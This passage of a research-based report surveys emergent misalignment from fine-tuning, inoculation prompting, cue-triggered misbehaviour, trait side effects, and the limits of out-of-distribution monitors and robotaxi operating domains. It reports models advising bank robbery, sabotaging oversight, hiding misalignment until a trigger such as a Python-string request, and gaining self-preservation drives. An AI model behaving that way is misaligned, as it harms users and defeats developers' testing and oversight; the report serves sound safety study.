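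Other teams have reproduced the main effect with many kinds of data. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced it with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. The team also found the effect in models without safety training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that more than 40 per cent of a small open model's answers were misaligned after training on wrong advice, compared with less than 5 per cent before.

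Training data can cause misalignment even when it is harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this caused some misalignment. A developer checking that dataset for dangerous content would probably have found nothing to remove.

These experiments used artificial data, and ordinary data would rarely contain so many bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad responses, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. Training on real programming tasks that rewarded cheating did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. The team also found that good behaviour spreads. Training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure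 code to 0.1 per cent, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that insecure code and praise for Nazis, which have no obvious connection as topics, are linked by the kind of person who would produce both. To predict text written by many people, a model has to learn to imitate many characters, which the paper calls personas. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give the output y for the input x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

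A few examples could shift such a choice quickly, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 99 per cent that the Assistant is helpful and 1 per cent that it is malicious. A helpful programmer hides a flaw in 2 per cent of answers and a malicious one in 60 per cent. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 30, so the probability of malice rises to 23 per cent after one example and 90 per cent after two. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it equally often, and the odds would not change. This calculation shows why the purpose of the code could matter so much, although training does not literally perform it.

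Wang and colleagues found evidence for the account inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, to find patterns that became more active after training on bad data. One of them is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pattern directly.

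The pattern may also be useful as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they do not know how well the method would find a problem nobody had anticipated.

The persona account explains results better than it predicts them. A programmer who leaves security flaws in code might be malicious, careless or joking, and the account does not predict which of these characters training will produce or how strongly. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

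### Inoculation prompting

If the effect of an example depends on what it implies about the Assistant, developers can change the effect by changing the context. Tan and colleagues do this with inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, they give each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. They leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In the first experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the researchers began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

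The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions for three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaws did not have this effect, which suggests that the instruction's meaning matters. Marks and colleagues compare this with a child who learns to bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

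Developers have to know which trait they want to suppress before they can ask for it, so the method offers little protection against a side effect nobody has noticed. Small changes in wording also mattered. Tan and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on written examples, but Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used the method in reinforcement learning for its products.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

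Inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* when they tested inoculated small models under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting bad training data with good data, which is more common in practice, can have the same effect.

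| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, bad advice with inoculation | 1.2% | The instruction used in training | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | A request to format the answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | Same request | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% for "bored on a road trip" | "Bored on a fishing trip" | 8.7% |

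Few users would tell an assistant that it is evil, but a programmer might well ask for a Python string, and many users might mention fishing. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" brought misalignment back in an inoculated model.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained a cue from programming. Wang and colleagues' rapid recovery with 120 examples may therefore have been less complete than it looked. Inoculation left less misalignment when the model itself had generated the training answers, or when the answers included written reasoning, but neither change removed all of it. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these methods worthwhile because they reduce misbehaviour both with and without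 the cues.

Developers would like to know in advance which prompts will act as cues. Kwon and colleagues tested whether a prompt's similarity to the inoculation prompt predicts the rate of misaligned answers, measuring similarity both in wording and in the model's internal activity. Internal similarity was the better predictor in both models tested. Its rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for wording. A rank correlation is 1 when a forecast puts the cases in exactly the right order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The study covered one family of models and two behaviours, and it did not show that the internal similarity causes the misbehaviour.

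### Side effects across 24 traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured side effects systematically and tested whether anyone could forecast them, whereas most of this research started with a surprising result and then tried to explain it. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking, flattery and a willingness to help with harmful requests. For each, they wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions.

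They increased one trait at a time in four ways:

- a system prompt that asked for the trait
- eight examples of the trait placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for stronger expression of the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained-only version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers applied all four methods to Qwen3.5-9B and three to each of the other two. They excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the intended trait had barely changed.

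Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The side effect of increasing trait A on trait B is

S(A → B) = (score for B after increasing A) − (score for B before)

The researchers convert each score s to ln[q/(1 − q)], where q = (s + 0.5)/101. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. They then average over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation to make traits comparable.

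Side effects were usually much smaller than the intended effect. In the median run, the average change in the other traits was 27 per cent as large as the change in the intended trait. But some side effects involved traits that matter for safety. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. It also made the models more punitive and less caring towards users. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

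The cooperation result contradicted a forecast based on human personality research, which finds that cooperative people tend to be kinder. In hindsight the result may look natural, since someone who asks for help with sabotage is also asking for cooperation. But some of the rise in compliance with harmful requests probably had little to do with cooperation, since fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B for other traits also raised it, by 0.56 on average.

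Hunter and colleagues call this common change "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift pointed strongly towards the pretrained version of the model, as if almost any further training undid some of the developer's earlier work. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

### How well anyone could forecast them

The researchers compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning.

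| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
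| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

Running the same experiment on other models, with the same data, gave the best forecast. Using a system prompt instead took much less compute, because it required no training, and still gave a useful indication. But it did no better than a forecast that ignored the intended trait and assumed that every run would have the average side effects.

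Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could read the trait definitions and test questions but not the results. Its forecasts were about equally good whether the researchers gave it a theory or let it use intuition, and the best version predicted the direction of change correctly 64 per cent of the time. The persona account, one of these theories, gave no clear advantage. Hunter and colleagues consider the account broadly right but incomplete, partly because it does not explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had different side effects.

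They also tested whether, when training for one trait raises a second, training for the second also raises the first. If so, a developer could train a test model to seek power, see which harmless traits rose with it, and then avoid training for those traits. Results in one direction barely predicted results in the other for fine-tuning (0.18), but predicted them moderately well for reinforcement learning (0.56).

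The study included only one run for each combination of trait, method and model, and changing the random seed can alter how a fine-tuned model behaves. The agreement between models suggests that the broad pattern is real, but any single figure could be partly due to chance. One language model judged all the answers. A second judge ranked a sample of them similarly, but the researchers only spot-checked the judgements against human ratings. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by definition, so not every side effect is a surprising generalisation. The training examples may also have hinted at traits besides the intended one. It is unclear whether larger models, or models trained in other ways, would behave similarly.

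### What a developer can promise

A rank correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in the order of the side effects and does not directly measure their size. That is good enough for deciding which tests to run first. A team that plans to fine-tune for cooperation now has a reason to check how the model responds to harmful requests, and it could try the training on a cheaper model beforehand. The tests are still necessary, because a forecast can get most of the order right and miss the change that matters most.

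Testing lets a developer make a firmer promise, but only about prompts like those tested. If a developer samples 3,000 answers and finds none misaligned, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for prompts from the same source is below about 0.1 per cent. The diluted version of GPT-4o would have done nearly as well on the standard questions, but a formatting request raised its rate of misaligned answers more than fiftyfold. Unless the developer can limit what people use the model for, users' prompts will contain cues that no tester has tried.

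On this evidence, a developer can say that a particular version of a model behaved acceptably on stated tests, including tests with cues from its training data, but cannot promise that a trained disposition will hold in all new situations or that training for a harmless trait will leave dangerous ones unchanged. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can therefore vouch only for versions tested since their last change.

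## Whether a system can recognise inputs it should not handle

A company that cannot test every input could still use a model safely if a monitor picked out the inputs the model would get wrong. The system would pass those inputs to a person or a simpler program and act on the rest. Supporters and critics of learned generalisation could both accept this, since it would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the danger. But most research on such monitors has tried to detect unfamiliar inputs, which the model does not always get wrong.

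### A score, a threshold and an action

While a system runs, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that differ from the training distribution. A program scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. If the input fails the comparison, the system does not use the model's answer and instead takes another action, such as alerting an operator.

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z for each of its K classes and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula:

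p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, and the largest serves as its confidence. If the confidence is low, the input may not resemble any of the classes.

Other scores measure how far an input is from the training data. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes two. One is the distance to the nearest training example. The other fits a probability density P to the training data and uses −log P(x), which is high where examples are sparse. Both usually work on the network's internal features, because comparing two photographs pixel by pixel reveals little about their content.

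Developers often set a detector's threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent as long as conditions remain familiar. They cannot choose a threshold that guarantees how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because they have no representative sample of inputs they did not expect.

### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a program classifies animals as cats or dogs by weight alone, and gives an animal of w kilograms a probability of 1/(1 + e^(8 − w)) of being a dog. An animal of 8 kg gets 50 per cent and one of 12 kg gets 98 per cent. A horse of 500 kg gets a probability with more than 200 nines after the decimal point, because the formula measures how far an animal is from the boundary between cats and dogs, and a horse is far on the dog side. Softmax has the same weakness, because it divides all the probability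 among the known classes and leaves none for "something else".

Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2019) that a common type of neural network also becomes highly confident far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that keeps moving away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region that extends forever. In almost every direction, the gap between the highest class score and the others then keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100 per cent. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot move away indefinitely, and the theorem explains the tendency but does not predict the confidence for a particular photograph.

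Distance in the internal features can also fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Dietterich describes a network trained on six classes of small photographs, which placed images of those classes away from the centre of its feature space. Most images from four new classes stayed near the centre, but others were placed among the known classes, where no measure of distance in that space could identify them as new. Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

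Confidence is still a useful score. A University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), cites a comparison of five scoring methods for images. No method was best for every dataset and model, but the largest softmax probability did best overall.

### Chow's rule

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when its expected error is too high, whether or not the input is familiar. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs C_e, a refusal costs C_r and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_e. The model should therefore answer only when

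p ≥ 1 − C_r/C_e

If a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as bad as referring the patient to a specialist, the model should answer only when it is at least 98 per cent likely to be right. A stricter threshold reduces errors among the answers but also leaves more cases unanswered, so developers report both the share of cases answered, called coverage, and the error rate on those cases. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 wrong has a coverage of 80 per cent and an error rate of 2 per cent.

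The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. Developers can check on familiar data that answers given with 98 per cent confidence are right 98 per cent of the time, but this may not hold for images from a new scanner. If only 80 per cent of those answers are right on the new images, each has the same expected cost as ten referrals, but the model still answers under the rule because its confidence is still 98 per cent.

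### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, avoids the need for accurate probabilities. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer takes n labelled examples that played no part in training and computes a misfit for each, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a permitted error rate α, the developer sorts the misfits from smallest to largest and finds q, the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the set contains every answer with a misfit of at most q. Then

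P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest misfit. If the new case comes from the same source, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 900. The argument works for any model, although a poor model produces larger sets. An engineer can let the system act when the set contains one answer and call a person when it contains several.

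The guarantee applies to average coverage across all inputs. A pedestrian detector could meet a 90 per cent guarantee with 95 per cent coverage by day and 45 per cent at night, if a tenth of the images were taken at night.

The proof assumes that the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which is no longer true under distribution shift. If the size of the shift is limited, so is the loss of coverage. When no event is more than 20 percentage points more or less likely in deployment than in training, coverage cannot fall below 70 per cent. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that weighting the examples restores the full guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed. But the weights are the density ratios from the discussion of forecasting, which are hard to estimate for images. If a waste sorter whose only classes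 are glass, paper and metal receives a battery, no set it can return contains the right answer, but it may still return a set with exactly one class.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

A detector that scores well in tests can also be nearly useless in deployment when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are unfamiliar, it raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are true.

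This detector does well by the standards of research papers. Its AUC is 0.99 out of a possible 1 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. But an operator would see about 53 false alarms for every true one, compared with about seven for the Epic sepsis model. To make half the alarms true, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent without missing any more unfamiliar inputs.

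The problem is smaller when unfamiliar conditions last for some time, because the monitor can average over many inputs. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained a network on simulated street scenes at dawn. They added a second part to reconstruct each image from the network's internal features, expecting it to do worse on unfamiliar scenes. They tested it on new dawn scenes and on scenes in other conditions, such as winter, night, fog and rain. The reconstruction scores of single images overlapped, but averages over 50 consecutive images completely separated dawn from the other conditions.

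Collecting 50 images at five a second takes ten seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. Ten seconds is fast enough to notice that the car has driven into fog, but too slow to react to a mattress on the road. The complete separation also comes from a single simulated dataset.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right

A more fundamental problem is that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some that the model can handle. If the model would have answered 70 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs correctly, rejecting all 100 prevents 30 errors but loses 70 correct answers. The company may have chosen a learned model because it can give such answers. The model also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that it gets 1 per cent of those wrong and that the imperfect detector above is equally likely to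 flag right and wrong answers within each group.

| | Inputs | Model's errors | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99,900 | 999 | 50 | 4,945 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 30 | 28.5 | 66.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,029 | 78.5 | 5,011.5 |

The detector catches less than 8 per cent of the errors. A perfect detector would raise no false alarms on familiar inputs, but it would catch only the 30 errors on unfamiliar inputs, or 3 per cent of the total.

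A safety engineer can still defend rejecting every unfamiliar input. By Chow's rule, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right should decline whenever an error is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a refusal, and in medicine or driving errors are usually far worse than that. The 70 per cent is also an assumption of the example. In practice nobody would know the figure for inputs that nobody has sampled, which is a case of epistemic uncertainty. The argument for rejecting all unfamiliar inputs is therefore strong for a surgical robot but weak for a translation program.

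Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject the model's errors. If f is the model and Ω(x) the right answer for input x, the model's scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The ideal monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. It differs from model to model, because models make different mistakes. This definition also avoids the need to decide what counts as unfamiliar. For example, when researchers brightened test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent. It is unclear at which step the photographs become out of distribution, but anyone with the labels can count the errors.

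The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each test image, to find out how much one would help. They tested two networks on three familiar image collections, each paired with nine unfamiliar sets. Some unfamiliar sets contained new classes, and others contained images that had been blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network. Even with new classes, where the model is always wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Unfamiliar images made up a large share of these tests, so a perfect detector would miss a much larger share of the errors where such images are rare.

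The choice of target also changed which of six existing monitors looked best. Guérin and colleagues still see a use for the monitors, since most can serve either purpose, but recommend building them from the training examples that the model gets right. For one simple monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, applies the same standard: a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever their origin.

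### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

The same research group has since compared three kinds of monitor on one task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small network to find the runway in simulated images from an aircraft about to land. They then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways and counted an answer as correct only if the predicted outline closely matched the true one. By that standard, the network was wrong on about 20 per cent of the images.

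One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. Another checked whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges were within the usual range of the training images. The third, meant to catch the network's errors, compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The figures below are per 1,000 images, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

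| Monitor | Errors rejected (of 202) | Correct outputs rejected (of 798) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Likely errors | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement each other. They also rejected 39 per cent of the correct outputs. A monitor that rejected images at random would also have been right in about 20 per cent of its rejections, so the first two were hardly better than chance at finding errors. The network was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that all three accepted.

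The results changed when the researchers damaged the images. With the lightest of three levels of random noise, the network was right on 68 per cent of the images, but the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected nearly all of them. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent, so rejecting everything was sensible. At that level, the monitor for likely errors caught only 6 per cent of the mistakes, because the noise had also disturbed the internal features it relied on. The monitor for unfamiliar images caught only about 16 per cent of the errors caused by a moderate frosted-glass blur.

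These results support using both kinds of monitor and running the check for unfamiliar images first, as Dario and colleagues recommend. They used deliberately simple monitors, and better ones would presumably discard fewer correct outputs. They consider the current loss of correct outputs too high for safety-critical use.

Another approach estimates the model's performance from measurable conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design such a monitor for a car that parks itself. They trace possible accidents to causes such as fog or poor light, and link these to evidence about the model and its data in a network of probabilities. While the car drives, sensor readings update the expected performance and the uncertainty around it. An engineer can see when fog has lowered the estimate,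 which a distance between internal features would not reveal. But the estimate responds only to conditions included in the network.

### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

Better monitors may reduce these losses, but theory limits what any of them can promise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They count the problem as learnable if, for every situation in a given collection, the algorithm's expected disadvantage shrinks to zero as the number n of examples grows:

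E[ R(A(S)) − R* ] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

Here S is the sample of familiar examples, A(S) is the detector the algorithm produces from S, R is the risk, and R* is the lowest risk any allowed detector could reach.

No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every possible situation if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Fang and colleagues show that detection can fail even when they don't overlap. Suppose a sample of street scenes contains no snow. The familiar source may produce snow so rarely that the sample missed it, or snow may come only from an unfamiliar source. The sample is the same in both cases, so the detector is too, and it will be wrong about snow in one of them. A larger sample would settle this case but not rarer ones. When the sources don't overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number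 of possible digital photographs is finite, but far too large for this to help.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples are added.

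Garov and Chaudhuri show that we can say in advance how many examples are enough if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size. But the number can be enormous, because the examples have to come close to nearly every familiar input. For example, a grid with ten steps in each direction has ten cells in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions.

Both papers are about guarantees that hold across whole collections of situations, so they do not show that a detector will fail in a particular one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work well because real data and benchmarks are often well separated. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The hard cases are new things that look like familiar ones, such as a new traffic sign with the shape and colours of a known sign.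 If the sign belongs to a new class, the model is also certain to misclassify it.

### Detection in a safety case

Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection could support a safety case at each stage of a system's life. Before deployment, it can reveal gaps in the training data or errors in the labels. In use, it can trigger a fallback, or show that conditions have changed so much that the model and its safety case need revision. They recommend setting measurable requirements from the start, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

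They also warn that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that works correctly 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1 per cent. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, but a safety case that assumes certain operating conditions gives no assurance outside them. Most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the learned component, and much less examines how they affect the whole vehicle or robot. A safety case needs to cover those wider effects, as the example of the misread stop sign showed.

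Detectors may be more useful as a source of records for the people who maintain a system than as an automatic switch. Dietterich suggests treating anomalies and near misses as early evidence of new ways to fail. Engineers can review these records later, so a false alarm takes some of their time but does not stop a car. Near misses can also reveal dangers that a check for unfamiliar images would not. In one of his examples, a car's records show that it kept the required two metres from a pedestrian, but it did so only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way.

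### Large models

Broad pretraining should help with missing features. Dietterich argues that a model trained on a wide range of images is more likely to have the features needed to tell a new object from known ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study of more than 500 image models that supports this. The study measured five aspects of reliability, including OOD detection, and found that most changes to training improved only one of them. Starting from a pretrained model improved reliability across the measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

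Hodge and colleagues cite a test in which the image model CLIP detected unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. CLIP needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but someone had to know them. They also warn that methods sensitive enough to notice small differences in meaning can fail badly with slight noise.

Outsiders cannot check which requests are unfamiliar to a language model, so researchers more often test whether it declines questions it would get wrong. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that standard tests discourage this by giving a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same mark of zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the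 expected score only above 90 per cent confidence, as under Chow's rule.

OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models from 2025 on short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The comparison shows that a model can learn to decline much more often while giving almost as many correct answers, though more than half of the answers the newer model did give were still wrong.

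More capable models are not automatically better at recognising inputs they should not handle. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 language models questions they should have declined, such as those that rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science. The best models of 2026 are much more capable, but these results give no reason to assume that they decline more reliably unless trained to.

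These methods could all miss the misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave when asked for a Python string. Such requests are common, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag them, and a model can give a harmful answer with high confidence. The internal similarity that Kwon and colleagues measured could help a monitor flag prompts that resemble a cue, but only if the developers already know the cue.

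## Limiting where a system may operate, with robotaxis as the example

A monitor judges an input only after the system has met it, but a company can also keep the system away from difficult conditions. If its robotaxis have never driven in snow, it can leave them in the depot when snow is forecast, so it matters less whether a detector would have recognised the snow. An operational design domain (ODD) defines such limits in advance. Supporters of learned generalisation can accept these limits because the system still handles new situations within them, and safety engineers want them because nobody can argue that a system is safe without stating where it will operate.

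Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has tested this approach in public. It runs thousands of driverless cars, and in 2026 it tightened their operating limits several times after cars had driven into conditions they handled badly.

### How engineers write, test and enforce the limits

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, includes weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic in its definition of an ODD. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups the conditions under scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Entries should be measurable, because two engineers can disagree about "light rain" but not about 2 millimetres an hour. Part of an ODD for an imaginary robotaxi service might look like this:

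| Condition | Limit | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Mapped streets with a speed limit of 40 mph or less | The map, before the trip |
| Rain | No more than 7 mm an hour | Weather service before the trip, sensors during it |
| Standing water | None that covers a lane | Flood warnings before the trip, sensors during it |
| Roadworks | None that close a lane | City permits before the trip, sensors during it |

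The company can enforce the first limit with a map, but it can't enforce a limit on roadworks that way. A crew may put out cones without telling anyone, and then the car has to recognise the cones itself. If engineers excluded roadworks because the car is bad at recognising them, enforcing the limit still depends on the car recognising them.

A company that defines an operational design domain (ODD) for its robotaxis must also decide how to treat conditions it did not list. If these count as outside the ODD, the car should avoid them but may be unable to recognise them. The company could instead count them as inside, but it would then be vouching for the car in situations it never considered. Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik compiled a checklist to reduce such omissions in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019). The checklist includes how up to date the map data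 are and whether they record temporary changes such as construction zones.

Engineers can rarely test every combination of conditions. If there are eight conditions with four values each, they can cover every pair of values in a few dozen well-chosen tests. Those tests would expose a failure that occurs only in rain and darkness together, but might miss one that occurs only when there are also traffic cones. Engineers run most of these tests in simulation and repeat some on closed tracks and on public roads with a person at the wheel.

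They also test what happens at the edge of the domain, since rain can get heavier in the middle of a trip. Under SAE's scheme, a car that drives inside its ODD without human help must also be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own, usually by stopping somewhere safe. This fallback works well on a quiet street, but stopping in a live freeway lane can be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

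Regulators also enforce the ODD. California requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to state the cars' ODD and certify that it designed them to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The state can restrict the company's permit if the cars do not behave as promised.

### The operating domain in an AMLAS safety case

Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building safety cases for learned components, and described it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). At each stage, engineers collect evidence and write part of the safety argument. The operational design domain (ODD) affects all six stages.

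| Stage | What the engineers have to show | Where the ODD comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe | Describes the environment the system will work in |
| Requirements | How accurate and robust the component must be | Sets the range of conditions over which this must hold |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Serves as the yardstick for relevance and completeness |
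| Model learning | That the model meets the requirements in the developers' own tests | Sets the conditions those tests should include |
| Verification | That it also meets them on data the developers did not use | Sets the conditions the independent data should cover |
| Deployment | That it still works inside the finished system | Supplies assumptions to check while the system runs |

Suppose a robotaxi service's operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions it may operate in, allows it to run until dusk. The engineers must specify how far away the car has to detect a pedestrian at dusk, collect training images taken at dusk, and keep a separate set of such images for verification. If the company later extends its hours to midnight, that ODD no longer applies, and the engineers can trace which requirements, data and tests they have to redo. Without a written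 ODD, the company might treat the extension as only a timetable change.

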